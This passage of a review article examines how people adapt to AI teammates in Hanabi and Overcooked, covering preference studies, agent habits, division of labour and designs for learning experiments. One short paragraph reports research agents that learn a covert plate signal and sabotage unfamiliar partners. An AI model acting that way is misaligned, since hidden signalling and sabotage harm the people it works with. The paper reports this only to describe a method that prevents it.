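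The blue card in the example had a predicted failure rate of 75 per cent. If a team played 100 cards like it and only ten failed, the gap would be 75 − 10 = 65 percentage points, and the players must have got information from somewhere else. If 75 failed, the gap would be zero. Someone who simply tends to hint at playable cards will also produce a positive gap, so the gap does not prove that the partners share a convention.

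The human figures below come from 425 games on hanab.live. Its community publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players.

| Gap in percentage points | Level-1 agents | Level-5 agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plays | 1.6 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| Right after a colour hint about the card | 1.0 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Right after a rank hint about the card | 3.7 | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| Right after a colour hint about a different card | not reported | 13.7 | 61.3 |

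After a colour hint, people and level-5 agents went beyond the literal content to almost the same extent. They differed much more in the last row, which shows plays that followed a hint about a different card. These made up about 4 per cent of all human plays, but less than half a per cent of plays by level-5 agents. Experienced players sometimes hint at one card to tell a partner to play another. A hanab.live player who brings this convention to a game with an off-belief agent will look for a message that the agent's hints don't contain.

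A larger gap does not mean better play. Level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points with each other, while the human games averaged 18.52. The measurements also come from people who had learned a system and were playing with others who might know it. They suggest what such players would expect of an agent, but not how quickly the players would abandon that expectation.

### Preferring the partner that scores no better

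In 2021, Siu and colleagues tested whether people prefer whichever Hanabi agent helps them score more. They recruited 29 adults, most of whom considered themselves experienced. After a practice game, each person played three games with SmartBot, an agent that follows rules written by a programmer, and three with an Other-Play agent. Half started with each agent, and nobody knew which was which. The researchers believed this was the first study to compare rule-based and learned agents as partners for people in Hanabi.

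Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). Yet people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it more reliable, felt they understood it better and thought it was the better player. The highest score anyone reached in a game with the Other-Play agent was 24 points. Three people reached it, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the form allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

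The study had too few people to establish that the agents were equally good. One person's three-game total was 57 points higher with SmartBot, while the next four largest differences, all of at least 28 points, favoured the Other-Play agent. With this much variation, the study could have missed a real difference of a few points per game. But even people who had clearly done better with the Other-Play agent still preferred SmartBot.

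The dislike came mainly from experts. The 19 people who rated their own experience highest rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and how well they understood it. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Drawing on research on expert decisions, Siu and colleagues suggest this is because experts recognise familiar situations and act on them without much deliberation. An agent with strange conventions makes that knowledge useless, while novices have fewer expectations for it to violate.

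Scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first. Since everyone changed partners between the sets, the improvement can't have come from getting to know one agent. It probably came from practice with the game and its interface.

In a larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people played four games with each of two agents. The researchers discarded the first game, which makes the ratings depend less on people's early confusion but also removes the period when they were probably learning most about their partner.

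Agents trained by off-belief learning received high ratings, as one would expect if people are more comfortable with hints that have little hidden meaning. But these agents also cooperate unusually well with partners they haven't played with before, including other programs, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people liked the plain hints or the agents' general competence.

Scores again predicted people's ratings poorly. Without a bot that moved at random, the correlation between score and rating was 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Excluding the random bot was sensible because a single agent that scores badly and that nobody likes can make score and rating seem closely linked, even if they are almost unrelated among the other agents.

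This weak link matters for research that replaces human players with imitations. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests agents with artificial partners trained on more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live and then improved by reinforcement learning. Tests like this can measure how well an agent scores with a partner that plays like a person, but not whether a person would want to play with the agent again.

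### Moves that players found questionable

The 2025 experiment also gave players a button to press when they thought the agent had made a questionable move. A click comes closer to the moment of misunderstanding than a rating after the game does. Of the clicks, 43 per cent came after the agent played a card and 13 per cent after it discarded one. That leaves 44 per cent for hints, the only other kind of move.

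These shares mean little unless we know how common each kind of move is. In the longest possible two-player game with a perfect score, the team plays 25 cards, discards 17 and gives 29 hints, so plays make up about 35 per cent of moves, discards 24 per cent and hints 41 per cent. Based on these rough proportions, plays attracted somewhat more clicks than expected, and discards only about half as many as expected. Most real games are shorter and less tidy, so the true proportions could differ.

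A failed play is easy to object to, even without understanding the agent's policy, because everyone can see that the card doesn't fit and the team has lost a life. A bad hint can look reasonable when the agent gives it, and nothing on the table shows that the agent failed to give a good one. One wasted card may also make more of an impression than thirty sensible moves, because people expect sensible moves.

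The layout of the game makes the agent look even worse. A person watching the agent throw away a playable card can see what the team is losing, while the agent has only the hints it has received. The discard may be a fair gamble based on those hints, or a correct response to one under the agent's own conventions, but it looks stupid to the person.

One kind of visible mistake is a dominated move, which wastes a playable card or a life when a better move was available. Siu and colleagues estimate that if an agent's rate of dominated discards rises by one percentage point, its rating falls by 9 points.

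That figure extrapolates beyond the observed data. Nearly all the agents had rates between 0 and 0.5 per cent, so the data cover at most half of the one-point rise, which would be worth 4.5 rating points. Siu and colleagues also describe a floor effect, since many agents could hardly have made fewer of these discards. With most agents near zero, the estimated slope depends heavily on the few that are not, and it may not stay as steep up to 1 per cent.

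The discards themselves are also unlikely to have caused such a large drop. Suppose an agent takes 30 turns per game and makes a dominated discard on 0.5 per cent of them. Over four games, or 120 turns, the chance that it makes none is 0.995^120, or about 55 per cent, so more than half of its partners would have rated it without seeing the mistake. The researchers measured these rates without human partners, and an agent might make more dominated discards when it misreads a person's hints. Unless it does, the discard rate probably correlates with something else that people disliked, such as the agent's generally poor use of the information they gave it.

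This is consistent with the clicks, which record moves people noticed. Removing an agent's few dominated discards might therefore barely change its ratings.

### The feeling of understanding a partner

In the 2021 experiment, one participant complained about the Other-Play agent: "I gave him information and he just throws it away." The player took the discard as disregard for the hint. But if the agent was using a code in which colour hints call for a discard, it may have been responding to the hint as it was trained to. Some players stopped trying to cooperate with the agent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where several of the researchers worked, reports that one participant got a headache from the stress of the agent's bad play.

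In the survey by Eger and colleagues, players who rated an agent's play as more intentional also tended to enjoy it more (a rank correlation of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement) and to think the agent more skilful (0.52). Each player gave all three ratings straight after the same game, so a good result could have raised them together. The correlations therefore do not establish that people like an agent more because it seems intentional.

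In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. They then rated how cooperative each partner had seemed on a six-point scale. Human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. On a question about predictability, human partners and Piers both scored 3.7, while Rainbow scored 2.3.

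Piers uses rules based on how people play, which may be why students found it as predictable as a human stranger. Rainbow had trained only with Piers, and the researchers expected it to do badly with anyone else, so its low rating is evidence about an agent with one narrow set of habits, not about learned agents in general. Students didn't know during the games whether their partner was human, but they found out before rating their partners, which may have favoured the human.

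The students rated their own contribution to the team about the same with each partner, at 4.5 with the person, 4.7 with Piers and 4.6 with Rainbow. Those who thought Rainbow less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher. Hanabi forces everyone to cooperate, which left little room for these ratings to vary. Still, a misread hint involves two players, and a person who blames only the agent has no reason to look for the convention behind the hint.

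The agents in these experiments are now old-fashioned. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi, and a model trained on text about human conventions might surprise people less. None of the experiments described here paired people with a language model.

All of these studies measured understanding by asking people to rate it. Siu and colleagues asked in 2021 whether players understood the agent's intentions, and Attig and colleagues asked how predictable a partner had felt, but neither study tested whether players could predict the agent's actions. A player might feel that SmartBot thinks as they do and still be surprised by the next card it plays.

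## How do people play around an Overcooked agent's habits?

In Overcooked-AI, the purpose of an agent's move is usually obvious, whereas a Hanabi player has to work out what the agent's moves mean. But the Overcooked agent may act in a place or at a time that doesn't suit the player, who can see this happen and respond by stepping aside, going another way, waiting, or giving up on a soup.

### What self-play agents expect from a partner

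Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one of three types of agent. The first type had trained by self-play, the second with a population of other agents, and the third with an imitation of a human player built from recordings of people playing together. Everyone played all five kitchens, each with a separately trained agent, so players had to learn a new agent's habits every time.

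A self-play agent's policy works best if its partner acts as a copy of the agent would. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a person who is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that isn't yet full. The quickest plan is for the person to turn round and add an onion while the agent serves the soup. An observer would guess that the person is about to pick up a plate and serve the soup themselves, but the agent heads for its own dishes as if the person were going to add the onion.

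To test these expectations, the researchers used each agent's policy to predict people's moves in the recorded games. The penalty for each prediction was −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gave the person's actual move, so the penalty is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. The self-play and population-trained agents predicted people poorly, while the imitations of human players did reasonably well.

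The agents trained with an imitation also scored significantly higher with people than the other two types did, but their advantage was smaller than in simulation, where the partner was a second imitation that could not learn. Carroll and colleagues guess that people made up some of the difference by working out how to get the self-play agents to perform well. This is plausible, but the agents trained with an imitation may also have lost some of their advantage because real people resembled their training partner less than the simulated partner did. If people were learning, the gap between the agents should have narrowed during each game.

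### Blocking and giving way

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, self-play agents usually moved around the kitchen in only one direction for any given part of the task. People had no preferred direction, so the two cooks often met head-on. The agent kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues did not count how often this happened, but giving way is the clearest human response in their account.

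The imitations of human players also got stuck in collisions, so the researchers had to add a rule that made them take a random action after three timesteps in the same position. People needed no such rule because they could see what was wrong and move.

Some newer self-play agents have the same habit. Zhang and colleagues found that some agents carrying an onion in the bottom left corner of the ring preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise trip, while others preferred to go right. A player who has learned to go round one way may therefore collide with the next agent they are paired with.

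Agents trained with an imitation of a human were more flexible, but they had a habit too. When carrying a plate to a pot, they took the shorter route even if a person was in the way, but when carrying an onion, they tended to adapt to the person's route. Their partner would have to learn to check what the agent was carrying before deciding whether to move.

A player who knows the agent's direction can always go the same way, but this may not save time. Suppose a trip takes three steps against the agent's direction and five steps with it, and meeting the agent head-on delays the player by six timesteps. Going the agent's way adds two steps to every trip, so it saves time only if the player would otherwise meet the agent on more than a third of trips. Someone who keeps bumping into an agent may have learned its habit and still choose the shorter route.

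### Waiting for a move that never comes

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents that used only the top pot stood waiting for the person to serve the soup from it, while the person had decided to fill the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues report that people used both pots, but don't say whether anyone worked out why the agent had stopped.

This habit is probably harder to notice than blocking, because a waiting agent doesn't stop the player from working the way a collision does. Once players understand the problem, they can serve the top soup first so that the agent can start working again.

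Players may sometimes have to guess what the agent is waiting for. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) imagine an agent that has learned to expect onions from its right. If a person brings them from the left, the agent may not react properly. The person could fix this by changing sides, but they can't tell that the side matters just from seeing the agent stand still.

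### The spoiled tomato soup

Some habits ruin the player's work instead of delaying it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen called Distant Tomato, which has orders for three-onion soup and three-tomato soup. The agent had trained with a pool of self-play partners that cooked only onion soup, because tomato soup takes many extra moves. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent ignored the tomatoes and added onions. The mixed soup matched neither order and was worth nothing.

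The player can't teach the agent to stop. Its policy is fixed, and it never trained with a partner who cooked tomatoes. Once an onion is in the pot, adding more tomatoes won't produce a soup that matches an order.

However, the player can try to fill the pot before the agent gets there. Suppose fetching each tomato takes 12 timesteps. If the player puts each one straight into the pot, the agent has 24 timesteps to add an onion between the first tomato and the third. If the player first gathers the tomatoes on counters beside the pot, they might load all three in about 10 timesteps. This takes extra moves, and it works only if the agent leaves the stored tomatoes alone.

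The player can also give up and cook onions, which would probably earn more points because onion soup is quicker to make. Yu and colleagues still treat the agent's behaviour as a failure, because a person may reasonably dislike onions and want to cook something else. The team's score doesn't reflect whether the player got to cook what they wanted.

These responses follow from the rules of the game. The example ends with the spoiled soup, so it doesn't show what players do next.

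### Objects left on counters

The efficient way to work in Counter Circuit is for people to leave an onion or a plate on a counter for their partner to collect. This fails if the agent has only learned to fetch its own onions and plates.

Agents can also use items on counters as signals that a person would miss. Sarkar and colleagues describe how this can happen when researchers train agents to score well with their own partners and badly with other agents' partners. One cook learns to put a plate in a strange place at the start of the game. Its own partner picks up the plate, but an unfamiliar partner keeps fetching onions, and the first cook then sabotages the game. A person who ignored the plate would have little reason to connect it with the later sabotage. Sarkar and colleagues developed a training method to prevent this behavior.

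None of the Overcooked studies described here measured how people respond when an agent ignores items they leave out. The closest evidence comes from a different game, in which people learned where to wait so that a robot would do what they wanted.

### Names for the player's moves

That game comes from *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021), in which 24 people each worked with a virtual robot to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift or break large rocks, while the person could move only small ones but was better at foreseeing which rocks would fall on the victim. The researchers identified 23 patterns in how the pairs adapted to each other. The table applies five of them to Overcooked.

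| Pattern | Meaning | Possible example in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a team member to start acting | Holding back until the partner begins its task | Watching which way the agent sets off round the ring |
| Following a team member's action | Copying what the partner does | Going round the ring in the same direction |
| Actively synchronizing actions | Using one's own actions to make the most of both partners' abilities | Serving from the top pot so that the agent can refill it |
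| Damage control | Preventing harm that the partner would cause | Filling the tomato pot before the agent can add an onion |
| Focusing on own task | Working without paying the partner much attention | Using the bottom pot while the agent waits at the top one |

Some of the other patterns are feelings, such as feeling alone, or discoveries, such as learning what a partner can do. The list helps describe what happened in a game, but finding one of its patterns does not prove that the person understood their partner.

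The researchers also sorted 21 of the participants by how they had adapted over the eight rounds. Eight did not adapt to the robot, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting for it, and seven took advantage of its behaviour by waiting on top of rocks that they wanted it to pick up or break. An Overcooked player who leaves a plate where the agent will collect it is doing much the same thing.

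But the robot was also learning to choose between three ways of working, and in the first three rounds it mostly tried them one after another. People who seemed not to adapt may have noticed a habit that the robot then dropped.

*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with a partner that behaved more regularly. Eighteen students crossed a field with a robot on a leash, collecting hidden objects on the way. An operator steered the robot by fixed rules. It followed the student when the leash was tight, and otherwise kept to a set route or went to the nearest object. Only the operator knew where the objects were.

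Judging by the leash, six students led at first and followed more over the four rounds, while another six mostly led throughout. The first group tended to score higher, but the groups were too small to be sure that following was the reason. One pattern in the study was "proactive following", in which the person predicts the robot's course and goes along with it. The students could see the operator, however, so some of them may have been trying to predict a person. In Overcooked, similarly, a player who leaves the corner before the agent arrives has anticipated its move, while one who leaves after a collision may only be reacting.

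### Waiting and taking the initiative

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses van Zoelen's patterns to describe artificial cooks. Its version of Overcooked has three recipes, each needing one ingredient from each cook, so the pair can succeed only if both choose the same recipe.

The researchers first trained agents with partners that had fixed policies. These agents learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after their partner in 85.5 per cent of episodes. The researchers then trained the NestRL agent with partners that also waited. It learned to go first, and did so in 79.6 per cent of episodes with new partners of the same kind. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues call this taking the initiative. The leash study has a similar pattern called "human leading", but none of the 23 patterns from the rescue game is named "taking the initiative".

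One cook has to go first, because two cooks who each wait for the other will make nothing. Agents that had trained only with fixed partners went first in just 23 to 46 per cent of episodes when their new partners could adapt, and some of these pairs deadlocked.

In the human experiment, 25 people played two rounds with the NestRL agent and two with a rival agent, PACE. Each round had five episodes of 40 seconds. The pairs delivered their dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE. On seven-point scales, people felt less rushed with NestRL (4.9 against 6.6) and less insecure, discouraged or irritated (4.3 against 6.2). They also thought it adapted to them better (4.4 against 2.6). They rated it as more proactive, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), even though taking the initiative had distinguished the agent in simulation.

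The researchers did not classify the human players' moves, so it isn't clear whether people did better because they waited and followed the agent's lead. The instructions may also have discouraged players from using what they had learned. Players were told that each of the four main rounds would have a different partner, although there were only two agents, so they had no reason to expect a habit from one round to return in another.

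Deliveries increased over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE. The same people played with both, so getting better at controlling the cook can't fully explain the difference. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues attribute the increase to the agent adapting to its partner. Its memory carries over from earlier episodes in the round, so its behaviour can change even though its policy is fixed. But the person could also have been learning to follow the agent. Erasing the agent's memory before the last episode would help test this. If deliveries stayed high, the person had probably learned something, and if they fell back to where they started, the improvement had depended on the agent's memory.

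### Which habits do players notice?

Players can report some of an agent's habits after one game with it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 73 people played once with each agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After each game, they rated how much they agreed with statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way" and "The agent was consistent in its actions."

Zhang and colleagues found that people rated the researchers' new agent less obstructive, less frustrating and more adaptable than the others. So 200 timesteps with each agent were enough for people to tell them apart by how much they blocked. But people also scored higher with the new agent, which may have made them more forgiving of collisions. The survey had no questions about waiting, wrong ingredients or ignored items, so it can't show whether blocking is the habit people notice most.

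We would learn more by looking at each person's answers to the two statements together. Someone who has worked out that an agent always goes clockwise should agree that it is consistent, even if it keeps getting in their way, while someone who has noticed only the collisions might call it obstructive and inconsistent. In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues focus on interference, frustration and adaptability, and do not compare answers in this way.

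An agent's habits could also be harder to learn if the agent adapts to its partner. In Cramped Room, Zhang and colleagues saw an example of their agent moving away from partners that were early in their training, which it tended not to do with better-trained partners. If it treats people similarly, beginners may learn that it gets out of the way, then find that it stops doing so once they improve.

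*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports an experiment with 40 people that measured blocking directly, by counting collisions between the person and the agent per delivery. This measure doesn't rely on the player's memory or mood, but it does depend on how many soups the pair delivers. If two pairs each collide 12 times in games of the same length, a pair that delivers four soups scores 3 and a pair that delivers six scores 2. Collisions per minute would be a useful second measure.

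### Workaround or better steering?

A player who collides with an agent less often over time may have learned to work around its habit or just become better at steering. The team's score may not reflect either change. McDonald and Gonzalez, for example, found that players delivered a growing share of the dishes while scores stayed flat.

Changing partners after practice would help here too. Suppose a player has six collisions per minute at first and two after several episodes with an agent that goes clockwise. The researcher then pairs the player with unfamiliar agents that differ in direction but are otherwise similar. The table gives the collisions per minute we might expect.

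| Partner in the test | If only steering improved | If the player learned to go clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent | 2 | 2 |
| A new clockwise agent | 2 | 2 |
| A new counterclockwise agent | 2 | 6 or more |

Half the players should practise with a counterclockwise agent instead, in case one direction is easier. Most people would probably improve in both ways, so the result with the counterclockwise agent would fall in between. Zhang and colleagues' self-play agents already differ in direction, so this experiment would be fairly easy to set up.

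Researchers could also look for workarounds in recordings they already have. The self-play agents in Cramped Room kept delivering soup through the top right corner. A player who has learned this route should be more likely to leave the corner when the agent has just picked up a soup than at other times, whereas a player who has only become better at steering might spend less time there throughout the game.

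## Do the score and the split of work change as play goes on?

If people learn to work with an agent, the pair should serve more soup over time or at least settle into different jobs. McDonald and Gonzalez tracked both over 20 episodes in Cramped Room. No other Overcooked experiment described here kept people with one fixed partner for so many episodes.

The researchers recruited 29 people on Mechanical Turk to play with an agent trained by self-play and 40 others to play in pairs. Everyone kept the same partner throughout. They then excluded people who had hardly moved or had left the web page for most of an episode, which left 23 people who played with the agent and 18 human pairs. Before playing with the agent, people sat in a simulated waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds, as if the program were looking for another player, so some of them may have spent the game trying to learn a person's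 habits. A questionnaire later asked whether they thought their partner was human.

The human pairs delivered more dishes as the episodes went by, but the scores of people paired with the agent showed no statistically significant change. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, far more than a person and the agent did together.

Yet the person's share of the deliveries grew. Since the total stayed about the same, the agent must have delivered less. For example, in a pair that always delivered five dishes, the person might have gone from delivering one to delivering three, while the agent went from four to two.

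### Why did the score stay flat?

McDonald and Gonzalez think that people probably kept learning, but that their improvement didn't show in the score because the agent could do most of the task by itself. Two human beginners have to develop a shared strategy from nothing, so their score rises as they improve.

With a strong agent, the score can stay flat while the person learns, if the person's work only replaces the agent's. A player who delivers a soup that the agent was about to deliver adds nothing, unless the agent makes good use of the time it saves. But the pairs were well short of 7.5 dishes, so a better player should have been able to raise the score, unless the agent can reach that figure only with a copy of itself. One test would be to pair the agent first with a cook that stands still and then with an expert player. If the two scores were close, the person would hardly affect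 the score, and a flat curve would be weak evidence about learning. If the expert's score were much higher, the people in the experiment had room to improve but didn't.

Alternatively, people may have learned nothing about the agent. Cramped Room has a single pot, so whoever reaches the finished soup first with a plate can deliver it. Players who only became faster at steering would reach it first more often, and their share of deliveries would grow.

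Players may instead have liked delivering because the score goes up when a soup reaches the serving area, which is probably more satisfying than dropping an onion in a pot. McDonald and Gonzalez observe that people seemed more inclined to deliver than to fill the pot, even though it made no visible difference to the result. The pay may have added to this, since players earned a bonus of 3 cents per dish, and anyone who thought that only their own deliveries counted had a reason to make more of them.

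Boredom could also have kept the score down. The bonus stopped at $1.50, or 50 dishes, so a pair that delivered five dishes per episode would have earned nothing extra in the last ten of its 20 episodes. A bored player should do less, but might still have made a growing share of the deliveries because delivering was easier. Delivering a soup takes one trip with a plate, while filling a pot takes three trips with onions. The human pairs had the same pay and number of episodes and still improved, so boredom can explain the difference only if people found playing with the agent more boring than playing with another person.

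Counting the onions each person put in the pot would help to separate these explanations. If players were improving, their share of onions and deliveries combined should grow over time. If they only preferred delivering, they would deliver more and add fewer onions.

The contrast with the human pairs could appear even if nobody learned anything about their partner, because a human pair contains two beginners. Suppose practice at steering lets each beginner add half a dish per episode by the end. A human pair would then gain a whole dish, and a person with a fixed agent only half a dish. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random. They present the experiment as a demonstration of their software, not as a definitive psychological study.

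### When does it pay to split the work?

Moving towards deliveries could have been sensible, because two cooks with one pot gain little from each making whole soups. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, worked out how much such cooks can gain. They call cooks generalists if they do every job and specialists if they stick to different jobs.

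Their formula adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a job gets when several processors share it. For two cooks it is

S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ),

where fᵢ is the fraction of the total time that subtask i takes. The value of sᵢ is 2 if both cooks can do the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. S is an upper limit on how many times faster two generalists are than one. It ranges from 1, where the second cook adds nothing, to 2, where they make soup twice as fast.

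A soup with one onion, for example, has four subtasks. The researchers assume that cooking takes 10 timesteps. The other times in the table are invented values for a roomy kitchen with two of everything except pots.

| Subtask | Timesteps | Fraction of time | sᵢ with one pot | sᵢ with two pots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take an onion to the pot | 4 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Cook | 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Take a bowl to the pot | 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
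| Take the soup to the serving area | 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |

With one pot, two generalists can work at most S = 1 / (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.075 + 0.075) = 1.33 times as fast as one. One generalist needs 20 timesteps per soup, so two need at least 15. With two pots, S = 2, so they could serve a soup every 10 timesteps. Mieczkowski and colleagues therefore expect cooks to split the jobs when there is one pot and to work separately when there are two.

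A low S means generalists gain little from working side by side, but the formula does not calculate how fast specialists would be. It also assumes that the cooks are equally skilled and that each subtask ends before the next begins, so it leaves out the time a cook can save by fetching a bowl while the soup cooks.

The researchers tested their prediction only on simulated agents trained in pairs. They measured specialization with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how two cooks divide their actions between jobs. It is 0 if both do the same mix of jobs and 1 if they have no job in common. The divergence can be low even when the cooks mostly do different jobs. If one cook spends three quarters of their actions on onions and a quarter on deliveries, and the other does the reverse, it is only 0.19.

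In an experiment with 48 small kitchens of equal size, the average was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. Across these kitchens, agents specialized less where the formula gave generalists more to gain (a correlation of −0.67). But agents also specialized when it didn't help. In another experiment, the researchers enlarged the kitchen without changing the best strategy. In one version, agents that made three-onion soup specialized more as the kitchen grew, perhaps because a narrow job is easier to learn, and their scores fell. People may split up the work for the same reason, so a clear division of labour isn't necessarily efficient.

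A person and a trained agent also differ in skill, so it matters who does which job. In another invented example, the agent fills the pot in 12 timesteps and delivers a soup in 8, while the person needs 24 and 10. If the two work at the same time and the soup cooks quickly, the slower job sets the pace. The pair can serve a soup every 12 timesteps if the person delivers, but only every 24 if the person fills the pot. The person should therefore deliver, even though the agent is faster at both jobs. Players in Cramped Room may have moved towards this arrangement, but their scores should have risen if it had helped them much.

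### Choosing the agent's job

People sometimes prefer a division of work that doesn't improve the score. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez let 116 people play with an agent whose role they could set. Before a round, they could encourage the agent, discourage it, or leave it neutral on each of two tasks, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. In other rounds the agent's settings were random and were either shown on the screen or hidden. Each person played three rounds with each of these partners in each of two kitchens, then chose a partner for a final round.

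Most people chose the controllable partner. With the score held constant, they also rated its effectiveness 1.55 points higher on a 21-point scale than that of the partner with hidden settings. An extra dish raised the same rating by 1.25 points, slightly less than control did. The figure for enjoyment was similar.

People rated the agent about two points more predictable when they could see its settings than when the settings were hidden. Being able to change the settings as well did not make it seem any more predictable, so knowing the agent's role was apparently enough, regardless of who had chosen it.

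In three of the five kitchens, including Cramped Room, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other combinations of settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. But some people may have chosen a clear split because they did not know which combination worked best, since before the final round a player had seen results for at most four of the nine combinations in that kitchen. In Forced Coordination, where the agent had to do both jobs, the vast majority encouraged both.

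### Do people take over what the agent does badly?

There is little direct evidence that the score or the split of work changes as play goes on. In Cramped Room, the people who delivered more soup were taking over a task that the self-play agent could do well.

The nearest evidence comes from what students say about chatbots. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026), some students described the AI as good at producing content and themselves as good at checking it. One called it a "very efficient but sometimes incorrect employee". This division of labour fits the AI's weakness, but it is harder to keep to than to describe. The study also compared teaching methods and found no evidence that they affected how students rated specialization and coordination.

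An Overcooked experiment could test whether people learn to take over the job their AI teammate does badly. Half the players would get an agent that wastes time when delivering, and the other half an agent that wastes the same amount of time when filling the pot. If people do learn this, the first group should deliver more over time and the second should carry more onions to the pot. If both groups deliver more, they probably just prefer delivering.

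### What a learning curve mixes together

A learning curve plots performance against the number of episodes played. In Overcooked, the curve can rise because players learn about their particular partner, get better at the task (for example, by fetching a plate before the soup is ready), or get used to the keys. The curve can look the same in all three cases.

An average curve can also misrepresent how individuals learn. Suppose each of 20 people works out what the agent is doing and goes from making three dishes per episode to six. If this happens in the second episode for one person, the third for another, and so on, the average rises gradually even though each person improved in a single jump.

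Small studies are also more affected by chance. In the NestRL experiment, each point on an agent's curve averages only 50 episodes. If the true delivery rate is 80 per cent, the standard error of each point is about 6 percentage points, so neighbouring points can easily differ by that much through luck. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues compared the slopes of the two agents' curves and found a steeper rise with their own agent (p = 0.008). Comparing slopes gives better evidence of a trend than comparing individual points, though either the agent or the person could have been adapting.

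Finally, the measure must be one that changes as people learn. McDonald and Gonzalez ran a second experiment with Slime Volleyball, a competitive game in which 20 people played 30 points against a trained agent. They used rally length as a sign of skill and saw little or no improvement, which they attributed to the game's difficulty and the short practice. But rallies get longer when players get better at returning the ball and shorter when players win points by finding the agent's weaknesses, so the two kinds of learning could cancel out.

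### Changing the partner to measure what people learned about it

Researchers could measure how many dishes partner-specific knowledge adds to the score by letting people practise with one agent, then giving half of them a new agent of equal strength and seeing how far their scores drop.

Two agents are rarely exactly equal in strength, so half the players should start with agent A and half with agent B. All the numbers below are invented and show average dishes per episode. Everyone practises for ten episodes before the test in episode 11.

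| Agent in episode 11 | Beginners with this agent, episode 1 | Practised with this agent | Practised with the other agent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 1.5 |

People who keep their agent have improved by 3.1 dishes since the first episode. Those who change agents lose 1.5 of these, so about half the improvement depended on knowing the partner. The other 1.6 dishes came from general skill. Agent B is slightly weaker, so a researcher who only moved people from A to B would have overestimated the drop at 1.9 dishes (7.1 versus 5.2).

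The drop may come partly from wrong expectations as well as lost knowledge. Someone who expects the new agent to go clockwise, because the old one did, may do worse than someone with no expectations. To separate the two effects, another group could practise with a different agent in every episode. If that group scored 6.0 with agent A, then knowing agent A would add 1.1 dishes, and wrong expectations would lower the score of people who had practised with B by 0.4. A short steering exercise before and after practice would show how much of the general improvement came from getting used to the keys.

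How long the drop lasts also matters. If people recover within two episodes, they can learn a new agent quickly, and most of what they knew about the first one was easy to replace.

Such an experiment needs more people than the one in Cramped Room. If scores vary between people with a standard deviation of two dishes, researchers would need roughly 28 people who keep their agent and 28 who change agents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 1.5 dishes. They should also use a kitchen such as Forced Coordination, where a strong agent can't do the whole job.

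### How long do people play with each agent?

Most Overcooked studies can't produce a useful learning curve because people play with each agent only briefly. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) had people play six rounds with six different agents. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) had people play three games with each agent, but each game was in a different kitchen. The 2026 version of *CooT* gave people eight rounds in a row with each agent, but its main results report only average scores.

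| Study | People | Rounds with each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 73 | 1 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) | 40 | 1 |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) | 119 | 1 |
| *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) | 30 | 3, in three kitchens |
| McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), main experiment | 116 | 3 in each of two kitchens |
| McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), first experiment | 59 | 2 in each of five kitchens |
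| *CooT* (2026 version) | 36 | 8 |
| Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) | 25 | 10, in two blocks of five |
| McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) | 23 | 20 |

The Hanabi experiments by Siu and colleagues fall in the middle of this range, with three games per agent in one experiment and four in the other.

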